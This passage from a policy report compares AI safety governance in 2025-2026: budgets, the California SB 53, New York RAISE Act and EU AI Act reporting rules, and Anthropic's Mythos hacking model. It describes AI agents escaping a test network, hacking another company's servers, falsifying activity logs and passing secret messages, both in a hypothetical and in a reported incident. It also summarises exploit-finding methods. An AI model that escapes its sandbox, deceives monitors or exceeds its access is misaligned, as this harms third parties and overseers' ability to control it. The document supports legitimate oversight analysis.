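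Competition with China makes delay harder to justify. Six weeks of extra testing, once a loss of revenue for one company, becomes a loss of national advantage, and an official who proposes it has to explain what China will do in the meantime. The competition also takes up testers' time. Three of the six tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI concern foreign systems or foreign regulation, and the Action Plan added another, checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation was useful, but it occupied the same small staff who would have to examine an alarming result from an American developer.

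One answer is that a lead is worth having only if a country can use some of it, and a few weeks of testing would take up little of a lead measured in months. Another is that if a thief copies a model, the lead disappears overnight, so better security helps with both safety and competition. Critics are most troubled that a lead of any size can justify not slowing down, since a narrow one could be lost and a wide one looks like proof that the approach works.

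Supporters of growth argue that delay also hurts people. If AI helps to cure diseases or raises wages, each year of caution harms those who would have benefited, although nobody can identify them. Regulation may also burden the wrong companies. Vance pointed out that small firms face endless legal costs under Europe's privacy law, and that some avoid them by blocking European users. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his speech as a defense of "permissionless innovation," the idea that developers should not need advance approval. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift."

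The pursuit of growth displaces safety by making governments partners of the companies they are supposed to check. Britain is a mild example. When the government renamed its institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and Kyle wanted more such deals to speed up growth. Even without corruption, a minister who hopes to open an office with a company soon will not welcome a warning that its new model is dangerous.

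Kyle's letter gives ministers' usual reply, that Britain will not be able to seize the opportunity "unless we mitigate its potential risks." The Action Plan offers some unexpected support for this. In it, the White House blamed the slow adoption of AI in fields like health care partly on distrust and on the lack of clear standards for reducing risk. If that is right, some safety work would attract enough customers to cover its cost.

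Energy policy mostly does not compete with AI safety work for resources. AI models need data centers and electricity, and both take years to build, so a government that waits will lose its options. The White House complained that American generating capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China built out its grid, and it proposed faster permits, federal land and lighter environmental review. These measures take up presidential attention and legislative time, but they take almost nothing from CAISI, since an expert on grid connections cannot test a model's virology capabilities. American officials could also inspect domestic data centers if they ever had the authority, and the plan called for some that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states.

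Military use creates stronger pressure to put adoption ahead of safety. Its supporters argue that rivals will adopt AI in their armed forces whatever the United States does, and that losing a war is also a catastrophic risk. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, twenty times what Congress gave CAISI for the next fiscal year. Once commanders rely on a model, removing it reduces readiness, and the officials affected by that loss have more influence than a testing office in the Commerce Department. However, soldiers also have a strong interest in equipment that does what they tell it to do. That interest is why the plan includes the DARPA program on control, which might not have survived if it had been labeled a safety program.

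Among other AI issues, child safety has the strongest claim to come first, because the harm has already happened and the victims are identifiable. In September 2025, parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Forecasts of biological risk can't compete with such testimony for senators' attention, and perhaps they shouldn't. Child safety diverts resources from frontier risks most visibly in Britain, where the AI Security Institute's new criminal misuse team took on child abuse images. But the remedies also overlap, so work on child safety could help build the capacity to deal with frontier risks.

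Jobs concern more voters than any other AI issue. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Vance had already dismissed such fears in Paris, saying that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who worried about it "really miss the point." The Action Plan made some provision for job losses, with a research hub on the labor market and money for retraining. Different agencies handle jobs and model testing, so the two issues compete mainly for political attention. But the same few executives warn about both jobs and weapons, and an official who has learned to discount them on jobs may well discount them on weapons.

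The dispute over political bias did the most damage to "safety" as a label. Concern about bias is reasonable, because if people get their facts from a handful of models, whoever shapes those models has great power over opinion. Vance's example was an image generator that drew George Washington as black. But many people had used "safety" to mean both stopping a model from explaining nerve agents and stopping it from giving offense, and by 2025 Republicans often heard the second meaning. The White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. This may have helped frontier testing survive. With bias and speech out of their remits, both institutes could present themselves as security bodies, and neither party wants to cut security.

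### Safety measures that cost little

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), think governments often don't have to trade safety against innovation, although most of these arguments assume they do. When LawAI announced their essay in April 2026, it acknowledged that some safety measures hinder innovation and that some deregulation carries real risks. But it said other policies would make people considerably safer with little harm to innovation, and that governments should adopt those aggressively.

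Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality." Bullock (2026) summarized it as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to act later. It is meant to replace two simpler positions. One is permissionless innovation, under which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise encourages voluntary standards. The other is the precautionary principle, under which developers must prove that a system is safe before they proceed. Both require confidence about where the technology is going. *Radical Optionality* notes that forecasters repeatedly predicted solar power would level off, while it grew by roughly 25% a year for more than a decade. If experts can be that wrong about solar power, a law based on a forecast of AI will probably be a poor fit for the technology that develops.

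The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, mentions unglamorous policies such as transparency, reporting, evaluations, cybersecurity standards and hiring more technical staff. With reporting, for example, a developer that has already run a dangerous-capability test spends a few days writing up the result for the government. Officials then learn about a dangerous model before they have to decide anything about it, and the developer need not delay the launch.

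Radical optionality faces two serious objections. Critics suspect that it suits the industry because it postpones every rule that would hurt companies. Keeping options open is also useful only if governments can act in time. Reporting and testing help a government receive and check a warning, but they do not let anyone delay a launch. If Congress needs two years to pass a law while models improve every few months, the law may come too late. Radical optionality is strongest as a minimum, since it leaves open what should happen when test results are bad.

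The Trump administration's experience also suggests that a government may not adopt a safety policy even when it is cheap. The Action Plan already contained much of the list. Publishing the results of tests the government has already run is probably among the cheapest safety policies. Yet in June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd 2026).

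### Budgets and staff

Budgets are a better guide than speeches to how governments rank risks. By its own account, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. The department that runs it plans to spend £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). That is a 9% cash cut for a body that had just acquired a criminal misuse team, and inflation will reduce the budget's value a bit more over those four years. For comparison, the same table lists £327 million for the Met Office, Britain's weather service, in 2026/27.

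Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counted the institute's £240 million as part of a £2 billion package to carry out the government's AI growth plan. Up to £500 million of the package was for a new Sovereign AI Unit, which had made the deal with Anthropic. Britain could therefore spend about twice as much on promoting AI companies through that unit as on testing their models. Even so, the testers had four years of planned funding, which their American colleagues lacked.

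CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026 consists of $10 million appropriated by Congress and $5 million from a federal technology fund, which is lending it $10 million over two years. The appropriation is a maximum, since the agreement between the two chambers provides "up to" that amount, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Britain's £66 million is worth $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, so CAISI had roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's money with the loan and a ninth without it. By IFP's comparison, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending.

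CAISI's funding is low, but the trend is somewhat more encouraging. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $27 million, close to IFP's estimate for a bare-bones version of the center. The request came before the stronger hacking models of 2026 appeared. Congress has tended to be more generous than the president to NIST, CAISI's parent. The administration wanted to cut NIST by $325 million for fiscal 2026, but a House panel chose to raise its budget by nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. In July 2026 Obernolte offered an amendment to give CAISI $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the panel considering the amendment, would have supported it, according to FedScoop, but Obernolte withdrew it because nobody could say exactly how much CAISI needed.

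Budgets are an imperfect measure because they leave out classified work, and the NSA does not publish how many people it assigns to frontier models. They are also a poor guide to an agency's influence. Transformer argued in 2026 that CAISI was "sidelined" rather than under threat, with officials elsewhere making the important decisions. Doubling CAISI's budget would not by itself have changed that.

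### What legislators think

Evidence on legislators' own rankings is weaker, and the closest studies were not designed to measure the change of 2025. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. However, local officials do not vote on rules for frontier models, and both surveys took place before Vance's speech.

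Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy, recording who engaged with the material rather than asking their opinions. Some emails contained expert information and others told a story. The stories drew about as much engagement as the expert information, which is useful for anyone trying to warn a government to know, although opening a link is far from drafting a bill.

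Text analysis covers more countries but in less detail. Stanford's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21% from 1,557 in 2023. Legislators were talking about AI more, but the count doesn't measure which risk they put first, because speeches on chatbots in schools and on engineered pandemics are counted the same way. A better study would classify each mention by the type of risk, separate passing references from proposals, and compare the months before January 2025 with the months after.

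### What the developers asked for

AI developers also supported the priorities that governments set in 2025. When the White House invited comments for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked in March for relief from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted material, more infrastructure and faster adoption of AI by the government. Google also wanted looser copyright rules, more energy and a single national framework, and it worried that export controls would hurt American firms. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed a government agency to license AI.

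Anthropic's submission combined safety with competition. It asked the government to keep its testing institute, improve its ability to test models for national security risks, and tighten controls on chip exports to China. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. An official who saw AI as a race could have granted most of these requests, and the White House adopted much of the list.

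OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $0.7 million to just over $3 million. Meta spent around $26 million. These totals are hard to interpret because companies report the subjects they lobbied on but not the positions they took, and much of Meta's spending went on matters such as privacy and competition law. Lobbying also did not reliably produce the results companies sought. Much of the industry wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025.

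By February 2026, developers who had signed the same statement on extinction in 2023 were funding opposite sides of an election. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million, over six times CAISI's annual budget. The political fund opposes candidates who favor strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards.

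## Laws that require developers to report: California, New York and the European Union

A company that volunteers a warning decides when to give it, whom to tell and how much to reveal, and officials have to guess at its motives. A reporting law takes most of those decisions away from the company. It also makes the warning easier to believe, because officials have less reason to suspect a company of advertising when it could be fined for not reporting. The federal government had no such requirement after Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so the reporting duties came from states and the European Union.

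### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm," such as a cyberattack costing at least $500 million or mass deaths from a weapon. They would also have had to pay for an outside audit every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

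OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make rules on national security. Anthropic first said that it would support the bill only with changes, and objected to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to lawsuits over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener rewrote much of the bill in August and removed the agency. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Eight of California's members of Congress asked for a veto and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The legislature passed the bill by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

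Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that the state's AI industry was one of his concerns. His stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size and ignored how people used them. It would apply strict standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large model but could miss a dangerous model that was small and specialized. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quoted his warning that the public might then get a "false sense of security."

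Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger. Biden's order had partly addressed this with a lower threshold for biological models, which California could have copied. But a year later Newsom signed a law that had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required much less of companies, so size alone can't have been the obstacle.

### SB 53: publish, and report the worst

After the veto, Newsom asked outside experts for advice. Their report led to what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around disclosure. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a mid-2025 draft still required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The legislature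 removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill, OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. When it launches a model, it must publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, so officials can learn about models that have not been released to the public.

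California's law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. California put loss of control in the same legal category as biological weapons two months after the White House left loss of control out of the Action Plan's list of dangers.

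A developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with things like wildfires and earthquakes. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
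- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behavior

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same Cal OES portal.

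Cal OES must review the reports developers send and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary each year. The law gives it no power to inspect a model, delay a launch or order a fix. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about it. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a startup below the revenue threshold must report an incident but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

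The law strongly protects the staff it covers. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a worker shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

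SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing the group. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of the law, so an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal has weaker protection than a safety tester. SB 53 does not protect either of them if they go to the press.

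### New York copies California, with a shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its computing and revenue thresholds match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

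New York's law differs mainly in its deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules, which Cal OES mostly can't. Fees on large developers will pay for it, so it could avoid the annual struggle for money that has kept CAISI small. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature first passed.

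Unlike earlier drafts, the final act does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, as the state policy firm MultiState noted. The lack of whistleblower protection matters less because New York's general labor law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. An ordinary engineer may be better protected in New York than in California.

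Illinois has since enacted a law of the same type, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

### The European Union: a law with a code attached

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

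The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. One victim is enough, whereas the second item on California's list requires more than 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage.

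"Without undue delay" is vague, and the Act leaves the detail to a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also gives companies two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

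The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

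The EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public. Like California's general law, though, it applies to breaches of law, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may not be protected.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
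|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed or operated in New York | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
| Incidents to report | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; some deception by models | Same list | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property, the environment or rights; the code adds serious cyber breaches |
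| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What the office may do | Review reports, pass them on, publish a yearly summary | Write rules, supervise, enforce some provisions | Demand documents, test models, order restriction or recall |
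| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Staff protection | Strong, but only for staff who handle critical risks | None in the Act; general state law applies | EU whistleblower directive, for breaches of the Act |

### One escaped agent under three laws

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model in a sealed network. The model is running as an agent, meaning that it takes actions by itself to reach a goal. It finds a flaw in the network's software, gets onto the internet, and breaks into another company's servers to look for the answers to its test. Nobody is hurt, and that company spends $2 million on repairs.

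Under California's law, only deception could require the developer to report this incident, because no one has stolen the weights, the cost is far below a billion dollars, and the loss of control has injured nobody. If the agent only used access that had been left open, the developer has nothing to report. If it also falsified its logs to hide from the people monitoring it, the developer would have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The exception for tests wouldn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking. The developer could still decide that it did not, without much fear of a lawsuit. New York's list of incidents is the same, so the developer could reach the same answer there, but from 2027 it will have less time to do so.

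The European code fits the case best because it covers cyberattacks that involve the model, with no minimum number of victims. A signatory would have five days to report. It could argue that it need not do so, since the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and the code calls for companies to manage risk throughout that life. Most likely, the developer would report the break-in to the EU without being required to report it to California.

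Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That reading is defensible, but Snow gave it before outside investigators reported later that month that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The deception rule describes this kind of conduct. A Cal OES spokesperson still told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

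Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. It is less clear whether a report within 72 hours would have changed much, since the attack was over in two and a half days. The bill's yearly audits might have helped more by finding the weak test environment beforehand.

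Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI also wanted tougher rules from California, which has the weaker law. The company had opposed the state's bill a year earlier. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One easy fix would be to drop the requirement of death or injury when a model gets into an outside system without permission. Companies would send in more trivial reports, but Cal OES can ignore those.

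These laws would handle the virus finding from the invented case in the first section even less well than the escape, because nothing has happened yet and so there is no incident to report. Under SB 53, the company could wait to publish a summary of the result until the day it launched the model, too late to delay the launch. It might mention the danger earlier in its quarterly summary, if it had assessed its own internal use of the model. In Europe, a signatory would normally have to give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it went on the market, and the AI Office could at least order the company to withdraw the model.

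### What anyone has enforced

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute exposes a weakness in making companies obey rules they wrote themselves. A company takes on more legal risk by writing a strict, precise framework than a loose one, because vague rules are harder to break.

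Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Reports to Cal OES are exempt from public records requests, and the agency's first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a flaw that others could exploit. But for the law's first year, voters have had almost no way to tell whether developers had little to report or were failing to report it.

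The attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and later served a subpoena. Bonta sued in November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

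These are allegations, and OpenAI can contest them in court. Still, Bonta's choice of law points to limits in SB 53. Under nuisance law, a judge can order a company to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine in such a case. The older laws also don't require 50 casualties. But a lawsuit comes months after the event, and the state had to press for facts that a better reporting rule would have given it within days.

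The EU's AI Office could not issue fines during its first year of supervision, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025 proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, but left the duties on frontier developers and their enforcement date unchanged. For critics who fear that a focus on catastrophic risks draws attention away from present harms, this is a better example than any of the extinction statements. The Commission, however, said it proposed the delay because the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready.

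### Whether Washington can overrule the states

After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, the White House tried to discourage such laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found most burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt (override) state rules, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

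The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that without an act of Congress, a court ruling, or an agency using power that Congress has already given it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By then, California's attorney general had joined 23 others in opposing the FCC's plans, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

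Supporters of preemption make a good argument that the NSA and CAISI know things about models that no state emergency office does. An engineered virus would also spread across state borders. Supporters say that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the country in its competition with China. Some Democrats agree that the job belongs to the federal government. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that he did not regret opposing the bill and wanted a federal institute instead.

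The states reply that there is no federal law to defer to. Overriding their rules before Congress writes its own would leave frontier developers with no general duty to report anywhere in the country. Ziosi and colleagues add that California's experience gives Congress evidence about what works. For example, SB 53's definition of an incident misses some break-ins, and a federal bill that copied it would miss them too.

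The complaint about fifty sets of rules is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. States have passed hundreds of AI measures on everything from chatbots to hiring, but New York rewrote its frontier safety law to match California's, and a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The thresholds exempt nearly every small company. A lawsuit claiming that the state laws burden interstate commerce would also be hard to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

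Under SB 53, Cal OES may accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it is then treated as meeting the state's standard. The legislature also shared some of the federal government's dislike of overlapping rules, and the same law bars California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

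## April to June 2026: the Mythos warning and the US order on AI and cybersecurity

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built a model so good at hacking that the company did not plan to release it to the public. No federal law required Anthropic to tell anyone, and President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office. Eight weeks after the announcement, Trump signed an executive order on testing such models, having cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order twelve days earlier.

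### What Anthropic disclosed

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically to hack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

To take over a machine or steal its data through a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. Anthropic's earlier models could rarely write one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with the older Opus 4.6 in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, the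 team graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control, on ten fully patched programs.

The team put a program and its source code in a sealed container, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw, and left it to work. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit one evening and found a working one the next morning.

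A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, since patched, gives an idea of the skill involved. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls run on it. When it sends data over the internet, it keeps a list of gaps, the stretches that the receiver has not yet confirmed. Each new confirmation removes the gaps it fills and may add a new gap to the end of the list. The code checked where a confirmed stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could claim a starting point about 2³¹ bytes away, which overflowed the 32-bit arithmetic, so that the starting point counted as both before the gap and after everything confirmed so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

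Some of the other examples were less alarming. Five million automated tests had missed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart, but failed to build a working attack from it.

Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The figure of "thousands" is an extrapolation from that sample, which was probably not random, since the company sent the most severe reports for checking first. For some unpublished flaws, Anthropic released cryptographic hashes, short codes that are computed from a document but do not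 reveal its contents. The company promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone could then recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April.

Officials rarely get evidence this strong of a danger from AI. The people who maintain OpenBSD could read the report, find the mistake in their own code and fix it, whereas nobody can check a warning about a future pandemic so directly.

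Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before other developers caught up. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine small exploits into a complete attack. Although Anthropic gave up general sales, the arrangement let it show its best product to some of the richest customers in the world. It promised participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay.

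### A company the Pentagon had blacklisted

Less than six weeks earlier, the administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI made possible. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon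 used the model.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage national security systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

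The Pentagon issued the designation under two laws, so the case went to two courts. A federal court in California blocked one designation in March, but the broader one stayed in effect, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. On 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the broader designation. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," MeriTalk reported. That conflict was the war against Iran, in which the military was reportedly using Claude, according to Tech Policy Press.

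In August the California court ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by a company whose services they had threatened to requisition. A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

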